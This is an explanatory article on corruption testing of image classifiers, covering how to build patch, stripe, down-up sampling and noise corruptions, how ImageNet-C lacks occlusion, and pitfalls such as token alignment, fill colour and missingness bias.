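# Testing image classifiers under patch occlusion, stripe masking, resolution loss and noise

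## What the test measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Researchers usually grade classifiers on clean photographs, but cameras in use also produce pictures with a post in front of the subject, too few pixels or too little light. A corruption test measures how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps on such damaged pictures. The tester damages the test pictures in a known way and by a known amount, then counts the correct answers again.

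Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and make four copies.

Patch occlusion covers part of an image with a black square. The experiments in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) place the square at random and vary its side from 8% to 80% of the image's height, so it hides from under 1% to 64% of the image.

Stripe masking lays parallel black bands across the second copy. In *Enhancing CNNs robustness to occlusions with bioinspired filters for border completion*, Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2025) laid diagonal stripes over pictures of handwritten digits and tried every combination of stripe width w and spacing s from 1 to 10 pixels.

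Down-up sampling shrinks the third copy to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it to 224 by 224 again. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of how models outline objects in remote-sensing images, uses bilinear interpolation in both directions, so each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest old ones. The enlarged copy has 50,176 pixels, as before, but no more detail than 3,136 pixels can hold, a sixteenth as many.

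To every pixel of the fourth copy, add a random number. This is additive noise, and *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the usual recipe for the Gaussian kind:

x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + εᵢ), with εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here xᵢ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and εᵢ is a fresh random draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. The "clip" operation sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

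The four copies have lost different information. The black square removes the part of the dog it covers but leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. Stripes also delete some pixels and leave the rest unchanged, but they spread the loss over the whole animal, so no large part of it disappears completely or stays whole. Down-up sampling keeps the dog's coarse shape and the lawn's colours everywhere but removes the whiskers and the texture of the fur. Noise changes practically every pixel but deletes no region. Local averages still preserve the dog because the random numbers are independent and tend to cancel. As long as clipping is rare, the mean of sixteen adjacent pixels has only a quarter of the noise of a single pixel.

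Noise alters each pixel independently, whereas patch occlusion, stripe masking and down-up sampling are structured corruptions, in which damage to one pixel is linked to damage to its neighbours.

Readers can't rely on a corruption's name alone to know what a tester did. *ROSE-SAM3* also has a corruption called "stripe artifacts", but it multiplies the image's brightness by a smooth wave. This produces lighter and darker bands with the scene still visible through them, which is much milder than a band of solid black.

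### Test sets and clean accuracy

A classifier is trained on one set of labelled images and tested on another. Its clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test images that it labels correctly. Accuracy on corrupted images needs to be reported with clean accuracy to show how much the corruption lowered the score. An accuracy of 60% under stripe masking is a drop of 2 percentage points for a model that scores 62% on clean images, but 35 points for one that scores 95%.

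ImageNet is the larger of the two datasets that recur in this field. The version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one correct label for each photograph. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers commonly grade their models on the validation images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives this reason for doing so. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labelling errors.

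In the average ImageNet class, the object fills 35.8% of the picture, so a small occluding square placed at random may cover only background. Also, 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Coarse shape is enough to tell a dog from a truck, but telling one terrier from another may depend on the detail that down-up sampling removes.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing would get 10% right, compared with 0.1% on ImageNet. A black square 16 pixels on a side covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image but only about half a percent of a 224-pixel one, so readers need to know the dataset to interpret a severity given in pixels.

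### How two kinds of model read an image

Most of the experiments on corruption concern convolutional networks or vision transformers, and the two take in a picture differently.

A convolutional network slides small filters, often only 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, in the same way wherever the pattern occurs. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's responses, so a unit in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and a unit in a later layer depends on a larger one. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured these regions in ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, and found that they were highly local in early layers and grew only gradually.

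*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts an image into a grid of squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, with a marker of its position. (The paper calls the squares "patches", but "token" avoids confusion with the patches that hide part of an image.) A 224-by-224-pixel image gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 tokens. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others. An extra token gathers the information the model needs for its final answer. Even in the first layer, a token can use information from anywhere in the image. Raghu and colleagues found that in the lowest layers of large vision transformers, some parts attend to nearby tokens and others attend across the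 whole image.

The four corruptions enter the two models in different ways. A black square of 32 by 32 pixels aligned with the grid blanks four tokens and leaves the other 192 unchanged at the input. Vertical stripes that repeat every 16 pixels or less cover part of every token. Noise changes all 196 tokens, and down-up sampling changes every token that had detail to lose. In a convolutional network, early responses far from a square don't change, but its border adds four long, sharp edges that weren't in the photograph. Edge-detecting filters will respond to these edges, and stripes create many more of them.

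If one convolutional network and one transformer score differently on this test, the cause may be their training data rather than the kind of model. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets after training on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million images. Their best model reached 88.55% on ImageNet and 99.50% on CIFAR-10. Raghu and colleagues found that the training data also affected how the models worked internally. When the larger transformers were trained only on ImageNet, their early layers did not learn to attend locally.

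### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption does not depend on the model under test. The tester draws the position of the square or the values of the noise at random and treats every model the same way. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds to this definition that a corruption changes how an image looks but not what it means.

An adversarial perturbation is the opposite case. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes it as "specially engineered to fool the model". The idea goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with an average size of 0.058 were enough to make one small network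 misclassify every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors. In another demonstration, accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial images also fooled networks with different settings or different training images, but the rate varied from pair to pair. In one case, a second network of similar design misclassified 6.6% of the altered images, all of which had fooled the first network. Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused the second network no errors either.

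Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the distinction into two formulas. Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions:

E over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

In words: pick a corruption at random, apply it to a random test image, and ask how often the answer is right. Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all small changes δ within a budget b:

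min over ‖δ‖ < b of P[ f(x + δ) = y ]

An occlusion test can measure average-case or worst-case performance, and the same black square can be used for either. If the square's position is random, the test is a corruption test and measures average-case performance. If the tester tries a hundred positions and keeps the one that hurts the model's performance most, the test is adversarial and measures worst-case performance, so its results can't be compared with those from random squares.

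The average has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on what somebody put into C.

### ImageNet-C and its gaps

For years the usual choice of C was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the ImageNet validation images. It has fifteen types of corruption in four groups, and each type has five severities. That makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per group, so that developers could tune their methods without using the test corruptions.

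| Group | Corruptions in the benchmark | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Developers may train a model on clean ImageNet and other data, but they should not train it on the benchmark's corruptions, and they have to say so if they do. Researchers usually report the results as a single number, the mean corruption error, which averages the errors on the fifteen corruption types after scaling each by an older network's errors.

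The table includes two of the four families: noise, as Gaussian noise, and resolution loss, as pixelation, which comes from enlarging a low-resolution image and so is a form of down-up sampling. Patch occlusion and stripe masking are missing. Snow, frost and the extra "spatter" corruption (rain or mud on the lens) obstruct part of the view, but none of them replaces a chosen region with a fill value and leaves the rest unchanged. Within months of the benchmark's publication, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) complained in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that it had three noises and four blurs but no occlusions. Nearly half of the final score therefore comes from noise and blur, and a model can do well on ImageNet-C without being tested on a covered object.

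Researchers who want to test occlusion have had to add it themselves. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* took most of its image corruptions from existing software packages but developed its own black square. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) includes patch masking and "sparse occlusion" alongside Gaussian noise, motion blur and JPEG compression. Custom masks differ in size, shape and fill value, so a result for one may not hold for another.

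ImageNet-C is also less suited to testing newer models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that many of these models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, where noise, blur and compression are common. In one such collection, they found images resembling the corruptions in all four ImageNet-C groups. A high score may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar corruptions. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including "stickers" and geometric shapes that cover parts of the object. It does not fill the gap left by ImageNet-C, because the stickers are pieces of other pictures, and the "vertical lines" distortion redraws the whole image as bent line segments instead of hiding bands of it.

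### From one corruption to another

If robustness is a single property, a model that withstands one of the four corruptions should also withstand the other three, so a tester can run the easiest test and infer the other results. If it is several properties, each corruption needs its own test, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Denoising images before classifying them can increase the error. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a denoising filter to images before ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified them, the mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think this is probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise, and this loss outweighed the gain on noisy ones.

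When a model's accuracy differs widely between corruptions, part of the gap comes from the model and part from how much of the image each corruption destroys. Li and colleagues tested a large vision transformer that labelled 99.8% of clean images correctly in a simplified task with 16 classes. Its accuracy was 88.2% on images overlaid with a checkerboard of light and dark squares and 24.6% on images with stickers. When they trained the same model on these distortions, it reached 97.8% on the checkerboards but only 67.4% on the stickers, which suggests that the stickers had destroyed more of the picture. The original gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two corruptions test separate properties. Separating the model's contribution from that of the damage requires controlling how much each corruption removes.

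## How to make patch and stripe masks

Patches and stripes both start from a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each pixel. Where the mask m is 1, the tester replaces the pixel x with a fill value v. Where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · v

Coverage, the average of m over the whole image, is the natural way to set severity. But masks with equal coverage can do different amounts of damage, depending on where the covered pixels lie, how they line up with a transformer's tokens and what fills them.

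### Squares and rectangles

To hide a fraction c of an image H pixels high and H pixels wide behind one square:

1. Set the side of the square to √c × H, rounded to a whole pixel.
2. Draw its top-left corner at random from all positions that keep the whole square inside the image.
3. Replace every pixel inside the square with the fill value.

A square patch that covers 25% of a 224×224-pixel image has a side of 112 pixels. Some testers set the side length directly rather than the coverage, as in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. Doubling the side length quadruples the coverage.

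Step 2 keeps the coverage exact by keeping the whole square inside the image. If the square's centre can fall anywhere in the image, part of the square will often extend past the edge, and a square meant to cover 25% covers only 19% on average. But squares that stay inside the image hide the middle far more often than the corners. The 112-pixel square has 113 possible positions in each direction, and 112 of them cover the centre, so it hides the central pixel in 98% of images. It hides a given corner pixel in fewer than one image in 10,000. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so a large random square typically hides a larger share of the subject than of the image.

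*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that testers can also use to make rectangles of varying shape. The tester randomly draws the rectangle's area A (mostly 2% to 40% of the image in the paper) and its ratio r of height to width (0.3 to 3.33), then sets the height to √(A · r) and the width to √(A / r). The tester also draws a random point for the top-left corner. If the rectangle doesn't fit in the image, the tester draws a new area, ratio and point.

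Drawing a new area whenever a rectangle doesn't fit inside the image favours small rectangles, because they fit more often. A square that covers 2% of the image fits on the first try 74% of the time, but one that covers 40% fits only 14% of the time. A tester who wants a fixed severity should keep the area and redraw only the position.

When there are several rectangles, they overlap and their coverages don't add up. If each of k independently placed rectangles covers a fraction a of the image, a pixel escapes all of them with probability (1 − a)^k, and the expected coverage is about

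1 − (1 − a)^k

Four randomly placed rectangles that each cover 15% of the image cover about 48% of it together, because they overlap. To reach 60%, each has to cover about 20.5%. These figures assume that every pixel is equally likely to be covered. Rectangles that must stay inside the image overlap more near the middle, so four squares of 15% cover only about 42% on average. The calculation therefore gives a starting value, and the tester still has to measure the coverage of the finished masks.

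### PatchDrop and other grids

A fixed grid avoids overlaps altogether. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, call their version PatchDrop:

1. Cut a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels on a side.
2. Pick M of the 196 squares at random, without picking any square twice.
3. Set all pixels in those squares to zero.

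Dropping M of the 196 squares removes exactly M/196 of the image, so dropping 100 removes 51%. Scattered squares leave fragments of the object visible across the image. A single square with the same coverage is 160 pixels on a side and always hides the middle of the image.

The mask grid can differ from a transformer's token grid. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) uses a 10-by-10 grid on 224-pixel images. Each cell covers 1% of the image, which makes coverage easy to set, but it is 22.4 pixels wide and straddles the borders between tokens.

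### Masks aimed at the object or the background

Random masks black out squares regardless of whether they show a dog or the lawn behind it, so Naseer and colleagues made two versions of PatchDrop that choose squares by their content. They used DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, to rank the squares by foreground information, measured by how much attention each square receives when the model forms its final summary of the image. Salient PatchDrop blacks out the squares that hold the top Q% of this information, and non-salient PatchDrop blacks out those that hold the lowest Q%.

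Q is the percentage of an image's foreground information selected for masking, which can differ from the percentage of pixels masked. Half of the foreground information may lie in only 10% of the pixels, so the tester needs to report both numbers. The ranking should also come from a model that isn't being tested. If each classifier's own attention determines the mask, every classifier gets a different mask, and the test becomes closer to an adversarial test.

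If the dataset includes outlines of the objects, severity can be the share of the object that the mask hides. *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026), a test of models that outline objects in surgical images, uses levels of 0–20%, 20–40% and 40–60%. For its simpler masks, it places a rectangle near the target's centre with a random offset, measures how much of the target the rectangle hides, and redraws it up to 50 times until that share falls in the intended range.

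The mask shouldn't follow the object's outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered whole objects in ImageNet photographs with masks that exactly matched their outlines. For classes such as sunglasses, the black or grey silhouette helped ResNet-50 identify the hidden object.

### Stripes

A stripe mask has four settings: the stripe width w, the spacing s between neighboring stripes, the angle θ, and an offset φ that shifts the pattern sideways.

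1. Choose w, s and θ. An angle of 0° gives vertical stripes, 90° horizontal ones and 45° diagonal ones.
2. For each image, draw φ at random between 0 and w + s.
3. For the pixel in column i and row j, compute t = i · cos θ + j · sin θ + φ.
4. Divide t by w + s. If the remainder is less than w, replace the pixel with the fill value.

The pattern repeats every w + s pixels and covers w of them, so the coverage is

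w / (w + s)

Here s is the width of the gap between two adjacent stripes, as in the experiments of Coutinho and colleagues. Other testers may measure spacing from the start of one stripe to the start of the next. Stripes 4 pixels wide with a spacing of 8 pixels cover a third of the image under the first definition and half under the second.

Coutinho and colleagues' hundred combinations of w and s give coverages from 9% to 91%. In ten of them, w equals s, so the nominal coverage stays at 50% while the stripe width varies from 1 to 10 pixels. These ten can be used to study the scale of the stripes separately from their coverage.

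The formula is exact only if a whole number of repeats fits into the image. For vertical stripes 10 pixels wide with 10-pixel gaps, the formula gives 50% coverage. On a 28-pixel digit image, these stripes cover between 36% and 64%, depending on the offset. On a 224-pixel image, they cover between 49% and 51%.

A tester can change a stripe mask's severity by changing the width of the stripes or by keeping the width and adding more stripes, which also adds more edges. Van Woerden and colleagues widened six evenly spaced vertical bars to increase coverage in steps of 5%. At 50% coverage, each bar on a 224-pixel image is nearly 19 pixels wide. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) varies the scale, with lines, grids and small squares of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. In a grid, two sets of stripes cross. If each set alone covers a fraction c of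 the image, together they cover 1 − (1 − c)², so two sets that cover 50% each hide 75% of the image.

### Lining up masks with tokens

Vertical stripes that cover exactly 50% of a 224-pixel image can either erase half of a vision transformer's 16-by-16-pixel tokens and leave the rest intact, or damage every token.

| Stripes | Tokens erased | Tokens half covered | Tokens untouched | Stripe edges inside the image |
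|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 wide, 16 apart, aligned with the grid | 98 | 0 | 98 | 13 |
| 16 wide, 16 apart, shifted by 8 pixels | 0 | 196 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 wide, 4 apart, aligned with the grid | 0 | 196 | 0 | 55 |

The aligned wide stripes erase 7 of the 14 token columns and leave the other 7 intact. Shifting the stripes by 8 pixels leaves no token intact. Only 2 of the 32 possible whole-pixel offsets line up with the grid, so randomly placed stripes rarely leave whole tokens intact.

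The narrow stripes put two black bands through every token, leaving each with half of its pixels. A convolutional network has no token grid, so the number of artificial edges (last column) probably matters more for it. At the same coverage, narrow stripes create about four times as many of these edges as wide ones.

The same effect occurs with squares. A 32-pixel square placed 8 pixels below and 8 to the right of an aligned position touches nine tokens instead of four. It erases one, covers half of each of four others, and covers a quarter of each of the remaining four.

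PatchDrop lines up exactly with 16-pixel tokens, but not every transformer uses them. Several of the models that van Woerden and colleagues tested have 14-pixel tokens, and one has 32-pixel tokens. In newer vision-language models, the effective token size can differ from the nominal one. *SpurLens* (2025) notes that Qwen2-VL cuts images into 14-pixel squares but merges each two-by-two block, so each effective token is 28 pixels on a side. A PatchDrop mask made for 16-pixel tokens will cover only part of many of these larger tokens. A tester comparing models with different token sizes should either align the mask to each model or use random offsets for all of them.

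Masks should also be applied after resizing and cropping. If a 16-pixel stripe is added to a 448-pixel photograph first, shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels narrows the stripe to 8 pixels, and interpolation softens its edges.

### Fill values

The fill value is easy to get wrong because networks don't receive raw pixel values. Software first normalises each colour channel by subtracting the dataset's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation d:

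z = (x − μ) / d

If a tester sets the masked pixels to zero before normalizing the image, they become black, which for ImageNet is about two standard deviations below the mean. Setting them to zero after normalization gives them the mean colour, a medium grey that Zhong and colleagues list as 125, 122 and 114 for red, green and blue on a scale of 0 to 255. Because "we set the masked pixels to zero" can describe either test, a report should state the colour on the original scale.

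The colour of the mask affects the results. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered 16-pixel squares of ImageNet images in random order and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all levels of coverage, from none to full. The average was 18.1% with black squares and 24.0% with squares in the ImageNet mean colour. The colour can also lead to a specific wrong label. With black masks, ResNet-50 often misclassified prairie grouse as black grouse.

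A uniform grey mask removes as much of the picture as a black one and is only less conspicuous, although Van Woerden and colleagues chose grey (128 in every channel) to simulate "partial information loss rather than complete blackout".

Some other fills let part of the picture through. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight colouring strategies and finds that painting each region in its own average colour hides less from the model than any single colour does. The effect grows as the regions get smaller, as expected, since averaging the colour within every small region produces a low-resolution copy of the original. The test then becomes one of resolution loss. Blur has a similar problem. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a network's summary of a mostly masked image had a similarity to its summary of the original of 0.740 with a grey fill and 0.918 with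 a blurred copy of the image as the fill (1 would be a perfect match). The comparison used only ten images, but the masks were the same in both cases. Filling the hole with a generative model is riskier still because, as Balasubramanian and Feizi note, it may paint a dog's hidden snout back in.

The right fill depends on the purpose of the test. A conspicuous box may be suitable for predicting how well classifiers handle real occluders. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* ranks 14 models under real occluders and under five artificial ones: white boxes, black boxes, noise, zebra-print texture and pasted objects. No two types give quite the same ranking, but most models move by only one or two places. When the occluder hides up to half of the object, plain boxes and pasted objects come closest to the real ranking. However, a conspicuous fill interferes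 with measuring how much a classifier can do with the pixels that remain.

### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is the error a model makes because it treats the mask itself as evidence about the label. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured it on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million), and trained both with the same simple image variations. They removed 16-pixel squares at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient, using the same ranking for both models. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

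When half of the image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Black squares scattered over a picture resemble a crossword. ViT-S's predictions remained spread almost evenly over the classes, as they should be on a test set with roughly equal numbers of images from each class.

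ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues masked the least salient squares first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause. They then measured how close in meaning the changed predictions were to the original ones. Once they had masked 25% of the image, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. When ViT-S's prediction changed, the new one was usually a related class.

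Changing the fill didn't remove the bias. The results were similar with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly guess the label of an entirely blurred image. The bias also appeared in three other convolutional designs and at every size of square from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi found the same effect of scattering. With black squares, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 18.1% when squares were masked in random order but 34.0% when the most salient squares were masked first. Salient squares tend to form one connected block, which looks less like a crossword than scattered squares do.

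Training can remove much of the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out, it kept its original answers much more often. Retraining ViT-S with half of the tokens deleted made little difference. The standard ResNet-50 evidently fails partly because it was never trained on such masks.

A tester can look for missingness bias by counting how often the model gives each answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, express the shift as a single number. If p(y) is the share of clean images that the model labels y, and q(y) is the share of masked images, the bias is

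Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

summed over all labels. It is 0 if the shares stay the same. For a model with two labels that it uses equally often on clean images, a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.19. A high value is a warning, not proof, since a model that has truly lost the evidence may also fall back on a favourite answer. The case is clearer when the evidence is still in view. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the model switched to "healthy".

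### Dropping tokens instead of blackening pixels

That scan also shows that transformers can have missingness bias if the tester blackens pixels. In Jain and colleagues' main comparison, both the model and the way of removing squares differ. They separated the two in a further experiment by blacking out pixels for ViT-S as well. ViT-S showed far less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they dropped its tokens, so both the model and the removal method contribute to the gap.

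To drop tokens, the tester deletes the unwanted ones just before the first self-attention layer, and the rest keep their position embeddings. If PatchDrop blacks out 100 squares, the model still processes all 196 image tokens, including 100 that encode black squares. If the tester drops those 100 tokens instead, the model processes only the other 96. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which compares six ways of removing regions from a vision-language model's input, also distinguishes black pixels, which still carry information, from tokens the model cannot attend to, which contribute nothing.

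Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, give eight examples of how the masking method can affect predictions. With black squares in the pictures, ResNet-50 labelled a panda as a soccer ball and a tennis ball as a mousetrap. Vision transformers labelled all eight pictures correctly when the same squares were left out of their input. The examples are illustrations, so they don't measure how often this happens.

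Blackening pixels tests how a classifier handles a visible occluder, while dropping tokens tests whether it can recognise the object from the remaining squares alone. Real obstructions, such as a post in front of the camera or dirt on the lens, change the pixels and don't remove tokens, so results from dropping tokens are weak evidence of how a model will perform in those conditions. It is also unfair to compare the robustness of a transformer with dropped tokens to that of a convolutional network with black squares, because the two models are taking different tests.

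Token dropping doesn't work with thin stripes. When a mask doesn't follow the token grid, Jain and colleagues drop every token it touches. With stripes 4 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, that would remove the whole image, because every token touches a stripe.

Convolutional networks can't drop tokens, but Balasubramanian and Feizi devised a similar method called layer masking. At every layer, the network computes only from the unmasked region and fills a thin margin with averages of neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge. In their test with randomly ordered squares, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 18.1% with black fill and 57.7% with layer masking. Both methods hid the same content, so the black squares themselves, rather than the missing information, caused most of the accuracy loss seen with black fill.

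### Checks before the test

Before running any model, the tester should compute the average of each finished mask and record the mean and spread of those averages. This catches overlaps, squares that hang over the edge and stripes that don't divide evenly into the image. Coverage has to be measured from the mask, because a black fill doesn't change pixels that were already black. In Coutinho and colleagues' test, the digits are white on a black background, so a black stripe shows only where it crosses a stroke. A mask with 50% coverage changes far fewer than half of the pixels in these images and adds no edges to the empty background.

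Coverage also doesn't measure how much of the object is hidden. If an ImageNet object is of average size, a square covering 10% of the image could miss it completely or hide 28% of it. Where outlines or bounding boxes exist, the tester can calculate the hidden share for each image. Otherwise, someone has to look at a sample of masked images at each severity. If people can no longer tell what the picture shows, the image no longer supports its label, and a wrong answer isn't evidence of a weak classifier. Discarding such masks is reasonable, but it makes the test easier, so the report should state the rule for discarding them.

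Finally, the tester should draw a new mask for each image. A program can easily apply one mask to a whole batch, and the score then depends on where that mask fell. The tester should also save the random seeds, so that every model gets the same mask on the same image. Averaging all the masks into one picture is a quick way to find mistakes. PatchDrop and stripes with random offsets should give an almost even grey, and squares that stay inside the image should give a smooth bright patch in the middle. Sharp outlines mean that the program has reused the same mask many times.

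## How to make down-up sampled and noisy images of comparable strength

Patches and stripes can be roughly compared by how much of the image they cover. Down-up sampling and additive noise cover nothing. The strength of down-up sampling is set by the factor k by which the image shrinks, and the strength of the noise by its standard deviation σ. A tester who wants all four corruptions to be equally strong has to decide what "equally strong" means. The tester also has to make the images correctly, because common software can easily do more or less damage than intended.

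### Shrinking and enlarging

To down-up sample an image N pixels wide and N pixels high by a factor k:

1. Convert the pixel values to decimals between 0 and 1.
2. Apply a low-pass filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The larger k is, the wider the filter has to be.
3. Shrink the image to N/k pixels on a side by keeping one value out of every k in each direction.
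4. Enlarge it again, working out the missing values from their neighbours.
5. Check that the image has its original size, and clip any values below 0 or above 1.

Most resizing functions combine steps 2 and 3. If N/k isn't a whole number, the tester should round it and report the size of the small image.

The filter in step 2 is necessary because a small image can't hold fine patterns. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, with light and dark alternating at every pixel, and a row of 56 pixels can hold only 28. If the tester doesn't filter out the finer patterns before shrinking the image, they reappear as coarser patterns that weren't in the photograph, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a fence with 50 evenly spaced pickets fills the width of a 224-pixel image, keeping every fourth pixel turns the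 pickets into 6 broad bands.

Resampling methods differ in how they filter. Take eight neighbouring pixels at the edge of a dog's coat, where the fur alternates between dark and light and the shadow next to it is evenly dark:

0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2

Halving this row leaves four pixels. The bicubic values assume that the fur and the shadow continue beyond the two ends.

| Method | Remaining pixels |
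|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, keeping the first of each pair | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour, keeping the second of each pair | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Area | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Bicubic, with a filter widened for k = 2 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.26, 0.19 |

Nearest-neighbour resampling doesn't filter, so the fur either disappears into the shadow or becomes a solid light area. Area resampling averages each pair of pixels and gives the fur the mid-grey it would have from a distance. Bicubic resampling takes a weighted average of eight pixels here, with small negative weights on the outer ones. It comes closer to an ideal low-pass filter but overshoots slightly at edges, which is why 0.19 is darker than any pixel in the original row.

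Enlarging a shrunken image can't restore lost detail such as fur, but the enlargement method affects what the test measures. Copying each value twice produces flat blocks with sharp edges, while bicubic interpolation produces smooth transitions. The software library yamle, which includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, creates the benchmark's pixelation by using area resampling to shrink and then enlarge the image. The result is blocky, so it tests the model on artificial edges as well as missing detail. A test of resolution loss alone should use a smooth enlargement method.

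### Differences between image libraries

Two libraries can give different results for resizing methods with the same name. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python library PIL widened its filter as the shrinking factor grew, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch kept a fixed width by default. With a fixed-width bilinear filter and k = 4, each new pixel is the average of the middle four pixels in a block of sixteen. The other twelve have no effect, so fine patterns alias almost as they do with nearest-neighbour resampling.

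Parmar and colleagues shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels in several ways and compared each set with PIL's bicubic version. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's internal features and is 0 for identical sets. PIL's bilinear version scored 0.64, the fixed-width bilinear versions from TensorFlow and PyTorch about 4.35, and nearest-neighbour 7.43. For comparison, faces from StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, scored about 3 against real ones. Widening the filter therefore mattered much more than choosing between bilinear and bicubic.

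When 300 faces were shrunk and enlarged again, the fixed-width filters gave worse reconstructions, and the gap grew with the shrinking factor. A report on down-up sampling should therefore state the library and its version, the filter used in each direction, and whether antialiasing was on.

Down-up sampling, like masking, belongs after the classifier's own resizing and cropping. If a tester halves a 448-pixel photograph, doubles it back to 448 pixels and then passes it to a classifier that shrinks its input to 224 pixels, the classifier loses almost no detail.

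### Adding noise

To add Gaussian noise, the tester applies the formula given earlier, drawing a separate random value for each colour channel of each pixel. The tester then clips the result and, as the last step, normalises the image for the network.

The strength of the noise depends on both σ and the pixel range. A σ of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 is equivalent to 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the tester adds the noise after normalisation, which divides ImageNet's colour channels by about 0.225, σ = 0.1 amounts to only about 0.023 on the 0 to 1 scale.

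Drawing noise separately for each of the three channels gives coloured speckles, while using one draw for all three gives grey speckles. Grey noise changes each channel just as much as coloured noise does, but the noise in the image's brightness is about 1.5 times as strong, because independent draws partly cancel when the channels combine.

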